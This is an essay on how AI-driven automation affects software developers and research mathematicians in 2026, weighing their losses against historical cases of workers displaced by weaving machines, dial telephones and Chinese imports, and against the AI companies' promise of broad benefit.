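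The data support a marked slowdown for the occupation as a whole, not a collapse. It is unknown how many of the 500,000 missing jobs are due to AI. Because so much else changed in 2022, the number was probably well below 500,000 at the start of 2026, when Crane and Soto's data end. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the gap among young workers was still widening in June.

The loss falls mostly on people who were about to start their careers. Employed developers in their mid-40s have so far lost little on average, and may have gained from the demand for senior staff. A graduate who can't find a developer job could lose a lot. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earn less than $82,460 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who would have started at about that level but instead takes a job at the national median of $50,980 earns roughly $31,000 a year less, not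 counting the raises that developers usually get later.

Even a pessimistic estimate of developers' total losses is smaller than the estimated benefits to consumers. Suppose that AI caused the entire shortfall of 500,000 jobs and that each person affected now earns the national median instead of a developer's median pay. Each would lose $85,000 a year, for a total of $42.5 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $183 billion a year that Americans are estimated to gain from using AI. If the companies' promise is about aggregate benefit, losses in software alone would not refute it. But the $183 billion comes from AI of every kind, so a full comparison would also have to include the losses of customer service representatives and everyone else who has lost work to AI.

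## What are mathematicians losing to AI?

Software developers' losses show up in job postings and payroll records. In 2026 AI advanced even further into research mathematicians' work, but few of the losses they describe are lost salaries.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026, the Erdős unit distance conjecture became the first fairly famous open problem resolved by a language model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Much harder problems followed within six months.

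On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations for fluid flow break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the answer under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of the computing at $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The proof seems eligible only through what Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes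 problem?*, calls a controversial loophole. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on the problem before OpenAI, announced a stronger result.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems across mathematics. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. For 42 percent it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within four days.

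One of the October papers narrowed down where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said in The New York Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics.

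Forty-five days later, on 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of a stronger result, the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros in question lie on a single line. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by the next day they had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accept it. So the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

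Even experts didn't expect this so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had estimated a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A student who began a doctorate in number theory in 2023 could hardly have planned for this risk.

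### How mathematicians earn a living

Most research mathematicians work for universities, which pay them to teach and do research. Grants pay for part of their research time, and for many doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorate). Endowments fund some posts, and a few mathematicians win prizes. Mathematicians rarely sell theorems, because anyone can use a published proof for free.

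Making proofs cheaper to produce need not create more work for mathematicians. A lower price for software can bring in enough new customers to keep programmers employed, but proofs are usually not sold. The number of mathematics posts depends on student enrolment, government research spending and past donations, none of which rises automatically when proofs cost less to produce.

The cost of producing a result has certainly fallen. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. The model made nearly 11 attempts for every problem on which it had something to publish. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result took about $1,000 to $11,000 of computing, still much less than a postdoc's annual salary.

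Mathematicians' jobs are also fairly safe in the short run, because nobody pays mathematicians by the theorem. Universities need someone to teach calculus even if AI can prove theorems. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, of MIT's mathematics department, expect teaching posts to last partly because universities change slowly. They point out that excellent online lectures have not replaced teaching in person, and that a university generally can't spend a mathematics endowment on anything else. Grants look less secure, because a funding agency that only wants a particular theorem could pay for computing instead, although one that wants trained people would still have to pay for their training.

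Proofs also affect mathematicians' careers because universities hire people largely for what they have published. The mathematician David Bessis calls this system the "theorem economy" and thinks it is ending. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 posts and the hiring committee prefers those with the best papers. A good paper is reasonable evidence of ability if it takes a year of hard work, but if AI can write one in three hours, all 100 applicants can submit an impressive list and the committee learns little from it. There are still 10 posts, but someone who spent eight years learning to prove theorems has lost the advantage this used to give. Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations.

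Nobody in this debate has produced figures showing job losses among mathematicians. Etingof and Gerovitch treat employment as a question about the future, and their evidence of present harm is that some young people are having second thoughts about mathematics. It is probably too early for good figures. Universities usually hire once a year and months in advance, so most people who started a post in autumn 2026 had accepted it before the Navier-Stokes result.

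Data on how many mathematicians have left for AI companies would also be useful. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) says that industry has attracted some with lucrative jobs while academic employment is precarious, but it gives no numbers. AI has made the training of those who move more valuable, at least until it can do their new jobs too.

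### Answers without understanding

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao signed and posted on his blog. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. It contains no complaint about pay or jobs. The medallists argue that the companies are pursuing the wrong goal:

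1. Mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for that.
2. Famous problems were a good measure of understanding, because a solution was a sure sign of new insights and methods.
3. After a solution, other mathematicians discussed and simplified the ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. Some ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses.
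4. Supervisors also gave problems to students, mainly so that the students would develop skills.
5. AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark. Mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", because the companies don't need anyone to learn anything along the way.

School exams have a similar weakness. Marks are a good measure of what pupils have learned as long as the pupils answer the questions themselves. If a machine answers them, the marks may be excellent even if the pupils have learned nothing.

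So far, the Navier-Stokes proof supports the medallists' argument. Two weeks after its release, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who signed the declaration, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the 166-page paper was not written for humans. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the work of three other researchers, who found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written proof. The computer had therefore checked a different argument from the one people were struggling to read.

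But understanding may come later. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier-Stokes paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Four other papers in the October release cite the result about the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues report that it had already made further work possible. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof, which is slow, but they had already spent 167 years on the problem without a proof.

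The threat to training seems more serious. A doctoral student needs an open problem that is hard enough to teach them something but easy enough to solve in a few years. AI is now likely to solve many such problems first. A supervisor could still assign a solved problem and ask the student not to look up the answer, but the student would get little credit for solving it. As with junior developers, it is unclear who will pay for beginners to become experts if their work is no longer worth paying for.

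The Leiden Declaration had raised some of the same concerns in June, before AI had solved any of the most famous problems. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in the Netherlands, is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, and has more than 2,600 signatories. Its first concern was that AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, though by September the medallists were more worried about having too many correct ones. The Leiden group also advised governments "Don't believe the hype", because companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That advice was out of date within months as a guide to AI's ability in mathematics.

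The Leiden group's other warnings have held up better. They objected to companies announcing results to suit the market before anyone could review them, and to AI output that doesn't credit the people whose work it draws on. They expected the harm to fall disproportionately on students and early-career mathematicians. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement had forced him to publish his own preliminary results in a hurry, which fits the first warning. The Leiden Declaration is more practical than the medallists' statement, which calls for urgent action but proposes few measures. Among other things, the Leiden group want mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, and governments to fund public computing and research laboratories that don't depend on industry.

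### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the September declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and later understood that topic much better than he would have if a teacher had simply explained it. So he accepts that people learn a lot from working on a problem, but he objects to the suggestion that understanding is the right goal for every mathematician. Some solve problems to understand, while others try to understand so that they can solve problems, and he thinks it has been good to have both.

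If Gowers is right, mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems have lost more than the declaration implies, because they lose a problem when AI solves it. Those who mainly want to understand will still have plenty of new mathematics to study.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the profession should have celebrated the Navier-Stokes result as it would have celebrated a person's. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), Gans makes several points:

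- People had worked on the problem for so long that any benefits of the search should already have arrived.
- Grigori Perelman solved a Millennium problem in 2002, and mathematicians awarded him a Fields Medal instead of lamenting that the problem was gone.
- Mathematicians offered prizes for solutions and never excluded computers.
- Anyone who values the search can still ignore the answer and work on the problem.

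Gans is persuasive about a single problem. But Perelman solved one and left the rest for other people, while OpenAI published results on 372 in a day and can presumably use the same model on many of those that remain. Gans also concedes that people don't really work on a problem while pretending that no solution exists.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. He compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Satellite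 navigation now makes this possible without any expertise, and nobody misses the difficulty.

The comparison to navigation works well for people who use mathematics as a tool. A navigator wanted to know where the ship was, and satellites locate it more accurately. The comparison works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. They mainly wanted a proof to show why it was true, and they don't yet have that explanation.

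M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich who responded separately, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames the profession for rewarding output instead. Departments count papers and citations, and they judge postdocs by their publication lists. He thinks it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His criticism is fair, and he is at the career stage where those lists matter most, but it mainly concerns who is at fault. Even if the profession is to blame, postdocs who followed the old rules will be worse off if those rules no longer work.

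Etingof and Gerovitch give the most hopeful reply. They want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first with a result, and concentrate on judgement, explanation and shared understanding. Mathematicians would decide which questions matter, interpret what AI finds, and repair and formalise the existing literature. Etingof and Gerovitch expect demand for this work because societies have long paid for pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge, and because people will still want to learn from other people.

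They admit that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too. They also argue that people with mathematics doctorates have had excellent prospects outside universities. That is less reassuring now than in 2021, because programming is an obvious alternative career for mathematicians, and employers have become slower to hire young developers. Even if the reoriented profession employs as many people as before, someone who loved finding proofs may not enjoy explaining proofs found by a machine.

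### Goods internal to a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished between external and internal goods, a distinction that helps explain why other work, or money, may not make up for this loss. He defined a *practice* as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or physics. He imagined a child who plays chess only because an adult offers sweets for playing and more for winning. The sweets are an *external good*, because the child could get them in some other way, and the child has every reason to cheat if nobody is looking. In time the child may come to enjoy the analysis and strategy for their own sake. These are *internal goods*, because nobody can get them without playing chess or something very like it, and people who have never played can't judge them well.

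Mathematicians get both kinds of good from their work, and AI affects each differently.

| Good | Kind | What changes when AI proves most theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | External | Possibly little, while universities need teachers |
| Prizes and fame | External | Harder to win without AI |
| Skill | Internal | People can still acquire it, but fewer employers may pay them to |
| Understanding | Internal | Could grow, if someone makes the proofs readable |
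| Discovery | Internal | Fewer open problems within a person's reach |

Standing among colleagues has features of both internal and external goods. MacIntyre counted fame and status as external, since people compete for a limited supply of them. But the respect of people who can judge a proof depends on the quality of the work and can't be bought. If colleagues can't tell whether a person or a machine had the ideas in a paper, that respect becomes harder to earn.

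Many mathematicians want to discover something that nobody knew, which they can't do once a machine has found it. Chess players haven't lost their goal in this way. Computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, but millions of people still play, because a player who wants to beat an opponent can always play another person.

In Derek Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026), the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz describes another loss. Archimedes once wrote to a colleague that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that Archimedes was writing to people like him, and that mathematicians are taking part in one search across thousands of years. Thompson calls science both a craft and a conversation, and thinks OpenAI has succeeded brilliantly at the craft while interrupting the conversation. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said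 after the October release that he had cried and that "they have annihilated my field of research."

Gowers's loss is less dramatic. His group at Cambridge has tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without the insights from that research, so the group has lost one of its main reasons for the work, though Gowers still thinks it is worth doing.

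Alessandro Masullo had drafted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without using AI. A colleague posted it within hours of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, according to Torres, readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Even if Masullo can repair the proof, he can no longer be the first person to prove the hypothesis.

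A profession can suffer harm without any dismissals, and employment statistics would record none of this. Suppose a mathematician turned down a finance job at $250,000 a year for a university post at $120,000. The choice suggests that the research, freedom, job security and other benefits of the university post were worth at least $130,000 a year more to them than those of the finance job. If AI takes away half of that extra value, the mathematician loses the equivalent of at least $65,000 a year on an unchanged salary, which is at least as much as each loser in the 1,000-person example.

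A cheque for $65,000 may be no substitute if the mathematician can't find comparable work anywhere, because they had already decided they wanted the work more than the money. Many mathematicians will feel less loss than this, or none. Strogatz himself is exhilarated on some days, and Etingof and Gerovitch think this is a particularly exciting time to be a mathematician.

### Free theorems and the promise to benefit everyone

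OpenAI made its results public, and anyone can download and check Alpöge's proof. If a company keeps its promise by giving everyone access, these releases are a good example. AI has also opened research to people outside the profession. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI has given people like Jin some of the internal goods of mathematics that it may be taking from others.

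In its announcement *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a major goal of its work is to "empower scientists to advance research and technology that benefits all of ...". The benefit to people outside mathematics is still small. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October result on the zeta function. Buckmaster thinks that deeper insight into the Navier-Stokes equations could improve models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft, but the proof hasn't yet provided much of that insight. For now, the people who can use the new theorems are mostly mathematicians, so the gains and the losses fall largely on the same profession. Mathematicians who needed the Riemann hypothesis as a step in a larger argument have gained, while some who spent their careers on partial results towards it may have lost.

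Strogatz complains that critics deride mathematicians as "guild protectors" whose guild is dying, as other guilds have before. The critics have a point, since mathematicians never owned the open problems and have always accepted that a rival might solve them first. Mathematicians may therefore not have been wronged. But a promise to benefit people concerns whether they end up better off, and people can end up worse off without being treated unjustly. The loss therefore counts on both the aggregate and the Pareto readings. On the aggregate reading, it may be easy to outweigh, because there are few research mathematicians and a useful theorem can help people for centuries.

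The companies could have published the theorems and still avoided some of the loss by allowing time for readable papers and proper credit, and by working with the people already close to a solution. Maynard said that the Navier-Stokes episode "could have been a wonderful proof-of-concept" of collaboration between people and AI. OpenAI has since consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to release its results, and has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand them. It said the group would not advise on the pace of OpenAI's own research.

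Once an AI company publishes a solution to an open problem, mathematicians lose the chance to solve it first, and better papers and more workshops can't restore that chance. The company has to justify that part of the loss by the answer's value to everyone else. This would be easy for a cure for a disease, but it is harder for a proof of a hypothesis that most mathematicians already believed, at least until someone can explain the proof.

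## What happened to workers whose occupations shrank in the past?

Machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries, and people in rich countries now live far better than their ancestors did. People who expect AI to benefit everyone often cite this history, but it compares generations, so it supports a promise about later generations more than a promise to the people who lose their jobs. On the lifetime reading of the mission, each person has to gain over their whole life. To find out whether that happened in the past, researchers have to follow the individual workers who lost their jobs.

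### Britain's handloom weavers

The machines of the early Industrial Revolution at first made weavers richer. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. Weavers still had to turn the cheap yarn into cloth on handlooms, usually at home. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) puts the number of weavers at 37,000 in 1780 and 184,000 in 1806. In their best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

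Many spinners who lost their work became weavers, but women who had spun wool at home in Cotswold villages found little to replace it. As Acemoglu and Johnson recount, workers stopped protesting against spinning machines after riots in 1779, and many economists came to think that new machinery would always be as painless as spinning machines had seemed.

The power loom then replaced hand weaving. Allen calculates that the slow first commercial model could compete only because weavers were so well paid. If weavers had still earned as little relative to labourers as they did around 1770, the loom would have had to run about twice as fast to be worth using, and its inventors might never have made one that fast. Programmers' high pay gives AI companies a similar incentive to automate programming.

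The numbers of weavers and the shares of cloth below come from Allen, and the wages from Acemoglu and Johnson. A pound was worth 240 pence.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly wage | Cotton cloth woven by power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 75 pence (in 1830) | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | – | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | – | 100% |

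Weavers' wages collapsed long before employment did. By 1820 their real wages had fallen by more than half, even though the trade still looked as if it was thriving if judged by the number of jobs. Weavers reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they were working six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day.

Power looms probably don't explain the whole fall in wages before 1820, because they still wove only a tenth of the cloth. There were also 56,000 more weavers than in 1806, all competing for work in a trade that was easy to enter. The machines explain the fall after 1820 much better. By the mid-1820s, a boy looking after two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

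The historian David Landes thought that so many weavers stayed in a badly paid trade because they were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson think this may be part of the answer, but that the lack of other jobs mattered more. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, machines already did most of the spinning, and no other industry was booming. The factories also preferred to hire women, whom they could pay less.

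Someone who took up weaving at 20 in 1806 would have seen the weekly wage fall 69 percent by 1830, when they were 44. That is slightly worse than what happens to the losers in the 1,000-person example. By the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as the remaining weavers. Cloth had become cheaper, but a family that could barely afford food gained little from that.

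### How long other workers waited

Wages elsewhere rose slowly, so even the weavers' children were unlikely to benefit soon. Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital, whose rate of profit roughly doubled. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. By 1900, output per worker was about 177 percent higher than in 1780, and real wages were about 150 percent higher.

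Workers eventually got most of the benefit, but many died before it came. In Allen's model, the high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages, so the early workers' sacrifice may have helped later generations.

Economic historians disagree about parts of this account. Estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, and Gregory Clark, whose estimate is the highest, thinks workers were the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages bought little more than before but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. By his figures, workers' pay kept up with the value of what they made, but the things they needed to buy rose in price relative to the things they made. If he is right, machine owners were less to blame for the slow growth in living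 standards. But these disagreements are about the average worker, and Acemoglu and Johnson consider the collapse of weavers' wages beyond dispute.

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) divides the last four centuries in Britain and America into four periods. Output per worker grew in all of them, but average real wages were flat in two, from 1770 to 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, and again after 1970.

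### When young people stop entering a trade

Bootmaking shows that an occupation can disappear with much less harm to the people already in it. In the mid-nineteenth century, it was Britain's fourth-largest industry and employed nearly a quarter of a million people. Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, traced English bootmakers from one census to the next as machines took over their craft. About 152,000 traditional jobs disappeared, and the industry created 144,000 new ones that required different skills.

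Nationally, that is a loss of only 8,000 jobs. But the traditional jobs disappeared in every county, while most of the new ones were in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, because the machines spread slowly and some customers still wanted handmade boots. Young men chose other trades. Vipond concludes that when a technology spreads slowly, creating opportunities for young people matters more than retraining established workers. Today's developers fit this pattern so far, with employment falling among the youngest and holding up among the experienced.

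### America's telephone operators

Telephone operators had much less time to adjust. Their job was one of the most common for American women in 1920. These women, most of them young, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, the main telephone company, then introduced dial telephones, which let customers connect their own local calls. In most smaller cities, the company switched all its customers over at once.

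*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 cities that switched to dial telephones by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. Similar cities switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. If young women's employment fell in cities that had switched but not in similar cities that hadn't, automation was the likely reason.

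The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed from manual to automatic switching. Only about 2 percent of employed young women had been operators at any one time, but most kept the job for just a few years, so perhaps 10 to 15 percent of an age group lost the chance to start their working lives this way.

Feigenbaum and Gross found very different results for newcomers and for women who already had the job.

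Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who reached it earlier, but this estimate is imprecise and can only just rule out a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. Women in their early twenties often became typists or secretaries, on similar pay, and teenagers more often became waitresses, on lower pay. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that hadn't previously employed secretaries. This supports the theory of new tasks, which predicts that employers find new uses for workers when automation makes them available. Cities that depended on manufacturing or were badly affected by the Depression adjusted less well.

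Feigenbaum and Gross followed the existing operators by finding the same women in censuses ten years apart. Because many of the women had married and changed their names, the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to match the records. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, and made the same comparison in cities that had kept their switchboards.

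- Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later.
- Those of any age who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.
- Older operators were also more likely to have left the city.

These effects are modest compared with the weavers' losses, partly because many women at the time would have left paid work within ten years anyway. A woman who had planned a long career lost more than the average. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 had new jobs a year later, though many of the women had first been unemployed and then earned less than before.

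Employment rates in these cities recovered because other women took other jobs, but most of the women who had lost their careers were no better off. Anyone who looked only at employment rates would have missed the harm automation did to them.

### What losing a job costs

The censuses do not record what the operators earned from year to year, but for later periods economists have been able to track workers' earnings through official records. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) studied people in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left when the firm was in serious trouble, mostly in the early and mid-1980s. It compared their earnings with what they would probably have earned if they had not left.

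In the long term, the displaced workers earned on average 25 percent less per year. Their pay started to fall before they lost their jobs, perhaps because the firm had already cut hours or raises. Age and sex made little difference to the size of the loss, but the local job market and the industry they came from mattered more. Even people who found a new job in a similar firm lost a lot. Losses were somewhat smaller among workers who lost their jobs in Washington State during the 2008–2009 recession, who earned 16 percent less than comparable workers five years later.

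For a developer on the median salary, a 25 percent loss would be about $34,000 a year. That is roughly half the loss in the 1,000-person example, but still only a very large benefit from AI would make up for it.

Losing a job can also raise a worker's risk of death. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched similar records for Pennsylvania men with death records from 1980 to 2006. In the year after they lost their jobs, long-serving men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, the rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, men who lost their jobs at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

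Sick people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of losing a job. Studying mass layoffs reduces this problem, because they depend more on the firm's troubles than on the individual's health. But the men in the study lost secure jobs in an American industrial state during a deep recession, and the effect could be smaller for people with more savings and better prospects.

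### Why gradual decline looks less harmful

*Individual consequences of occupational decline*, a Swedish study by Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), found much smaller losses. It compared workers whose occupations shrank over the following decades with similar workers in other occupations, and used old forecasts of employment in each occupation to focus on declines that people couldn't have foreseen. Between 1986 and 2013, workers in the declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less in total than the others. Those who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost as much as 8 to 11 percent.

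The Pennsylvania and Swedish results are compatible because they are averages over different groups. The Pennsylvania result covers only people who lost their jobs, while the Swedish result covers everyone in the occupation, including people who kept theirs. Suppose 10 of an occupation's 100 workers lose their jobs and earn 25 percent less from then on, while the other 90 earn the same as before. The average loss for the occupation is 2.5 percent, which is within the Swedish range, even though each of the 10 has lost as much as a displaced worker in Pennsylvania.

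Slow decline also does less harm in itself. Employers can cut staff by not replacing people who retire or leave. Workers who see trouble coming can look for another job while they still have a salary, and wait for a good offer. After a mass layoff, hundreds of people with the same skills look for work in the same town at once. Sweden may also have been an easier place to lose a job than Pennsylvania in the 1980s, and some of the Swedish workers spent time in retraining.

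The speed of job losses from AI may therefore matter as much as their eventual number. If software companies shrink mainly by hiring fewer graduates, today's developers may lose only a few percent of their lifetime earnings on average. But if companies lay off thousands of developers in the same year, the Pennsylvania figures are a better guide to what those developers will lose.

### A small national gain and large local losses

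Trade provides the clearest measured case of a country gaining while particular places lose. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, US imports of cheap Chinese goods grew very fast. Shoppers paid less, and American factories that made furniture, toys, clothing and similar goods closed. The effect on workers was much like that of a machine that could suddenly do their work more cheaply.

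*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that imports from China cost 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) estimated that the country as a whole gained, but only by about 0.2 percent, equivalent to $100 a year for someone earning $50,000. Its model also attributes far fewer lost jobs to China, about 550,000 in manufacturing. Using a similar model, Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2023) found that the worst-affected groups of workers lost up to five times as much as the average American gained.

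*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that most people in the towns affected by Chinese imports neither found other jobs nor moved away, although economists had generally expected them to do one or the other. The imports had stopped gaining market share by about 2010, but in 2019 the most exposed towns still had lower incomes and a smaller share of people in work. Other industries had made up for only about 14 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs. Even with generous assumptions about how much shoppers saved from lower prices, many of these towns had become poorer on average.

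A later paper by Autor, Dorn and other colleagues, *Places versus People* (2025), reports that after 2010 the number of jobs in the affected places more than fully recovered, although the share of people in work did not. As with the telephone operators, the local economy adjusted by employing different people. The new jobs, often in low-paid services, went mainly to immigrants and to young people who had been children when the factories closed. Few former factory workers moved into them.

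This is strong evidence against relying on growth to make up for individual losses. Trade with China narrowly passed the test on the aggregate reading, but it failed on the lifetime reading for a large number of people, even after nearly two decades of further economic growth.

### How developers and mathematicians compare

Software developers have several advantages over weavers and factory workers. They are well paid, so many can live on savings while they look for work. Most have degrees and live in or near large cities with many employers. Unlike weavers' skills, which were useful for little except weaving, their skills are also useful outside the software industry.

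Manning and Aguirre (2026) tried to measure such advantages in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job, based on the workers' savings, their age, the density of their local job market and how easily their skills transfer to other work. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers in the study, were both highly exposed and poorly equipped to adapt. Most of them did clerical and administrative work.

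So the professions that attract the most attention in debates about AI are probably not the ones whose workers would be hurt most by losing a job. A 58-year-old secretary in a small town has fewer options than a 30-year-old programmer in Seattle. But this kind of score describes what workers bring to a job search and can't show how many jobs there will be. Being young may also not protect workers much, since displaced workers' losses in the Pennsylvania study hardly depended on their age.

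Mathematicians are harder to compare with these cases. They are highly educated, and those with permanent posts have more security than any weaver or operator did. If universities still need teachers, the profession may shrink as bootmaking did, with established people staying and young people going elsewhere. But the studies measure employment and earnings, so they would miss most of what mathematicians say they are losing now. Some weavers may have stayed poor to keep their independence, which may be the closest historical parallel to that loss.

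AI's effects could be worse than those of past technologies, partly because it can spread faster. Power looms took more than 30 years to go from weaving 1 percent of Britain's cotton cloth to 95 percent, and AT&T took nearly 60 years to finish replacing its telephone operators, even though each city changed overnight. Companies can start using a new AI model on the day of its release, without building a factory or rewiring a telephone exchange. They still need time to reorganise their work around it, which is probably one reason why few experienced developers have lost their jobs so far.

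The other difference is that AI can affect many occupations at once. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that dial telephones directly threatened a much smaller share of all jobs than AI may. A young woman who could no longer become a telephone operator could become a typist, because offices wanted more typists and no machine had yet taken over their work. A software developer looking for similar work today might consider data analysis, technical writing or teaching programming, but AI can already do much of the work in all three.

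## Is it fair for a few professions to bear the cost?

Trade with China made the average American slightly richer and many factory workers much poorer. If AI has the same effect on translators, programmers or mathematicians, someone could still defend the result as fair. The defence would go roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a right to continuing demand for their work.
2. If societies had protected every job in the past, today's workers would be far poorer.
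3. Delaying AI also harms people, such as patients waiting for a treatment.
4. Someone who didn't know their future occupation would choose a society that innovates.
5. So a society may let AI ruin a few professions.

All four premises are partly true, and together they make a good case for allowing the technology, but a much weaker one for leaving the whole cost with the people who lose their work.

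### Rights and expectations

John Stuart Mill defended the first premise in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, but that society gives "disappointed competitors" no right to protection and interferes only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

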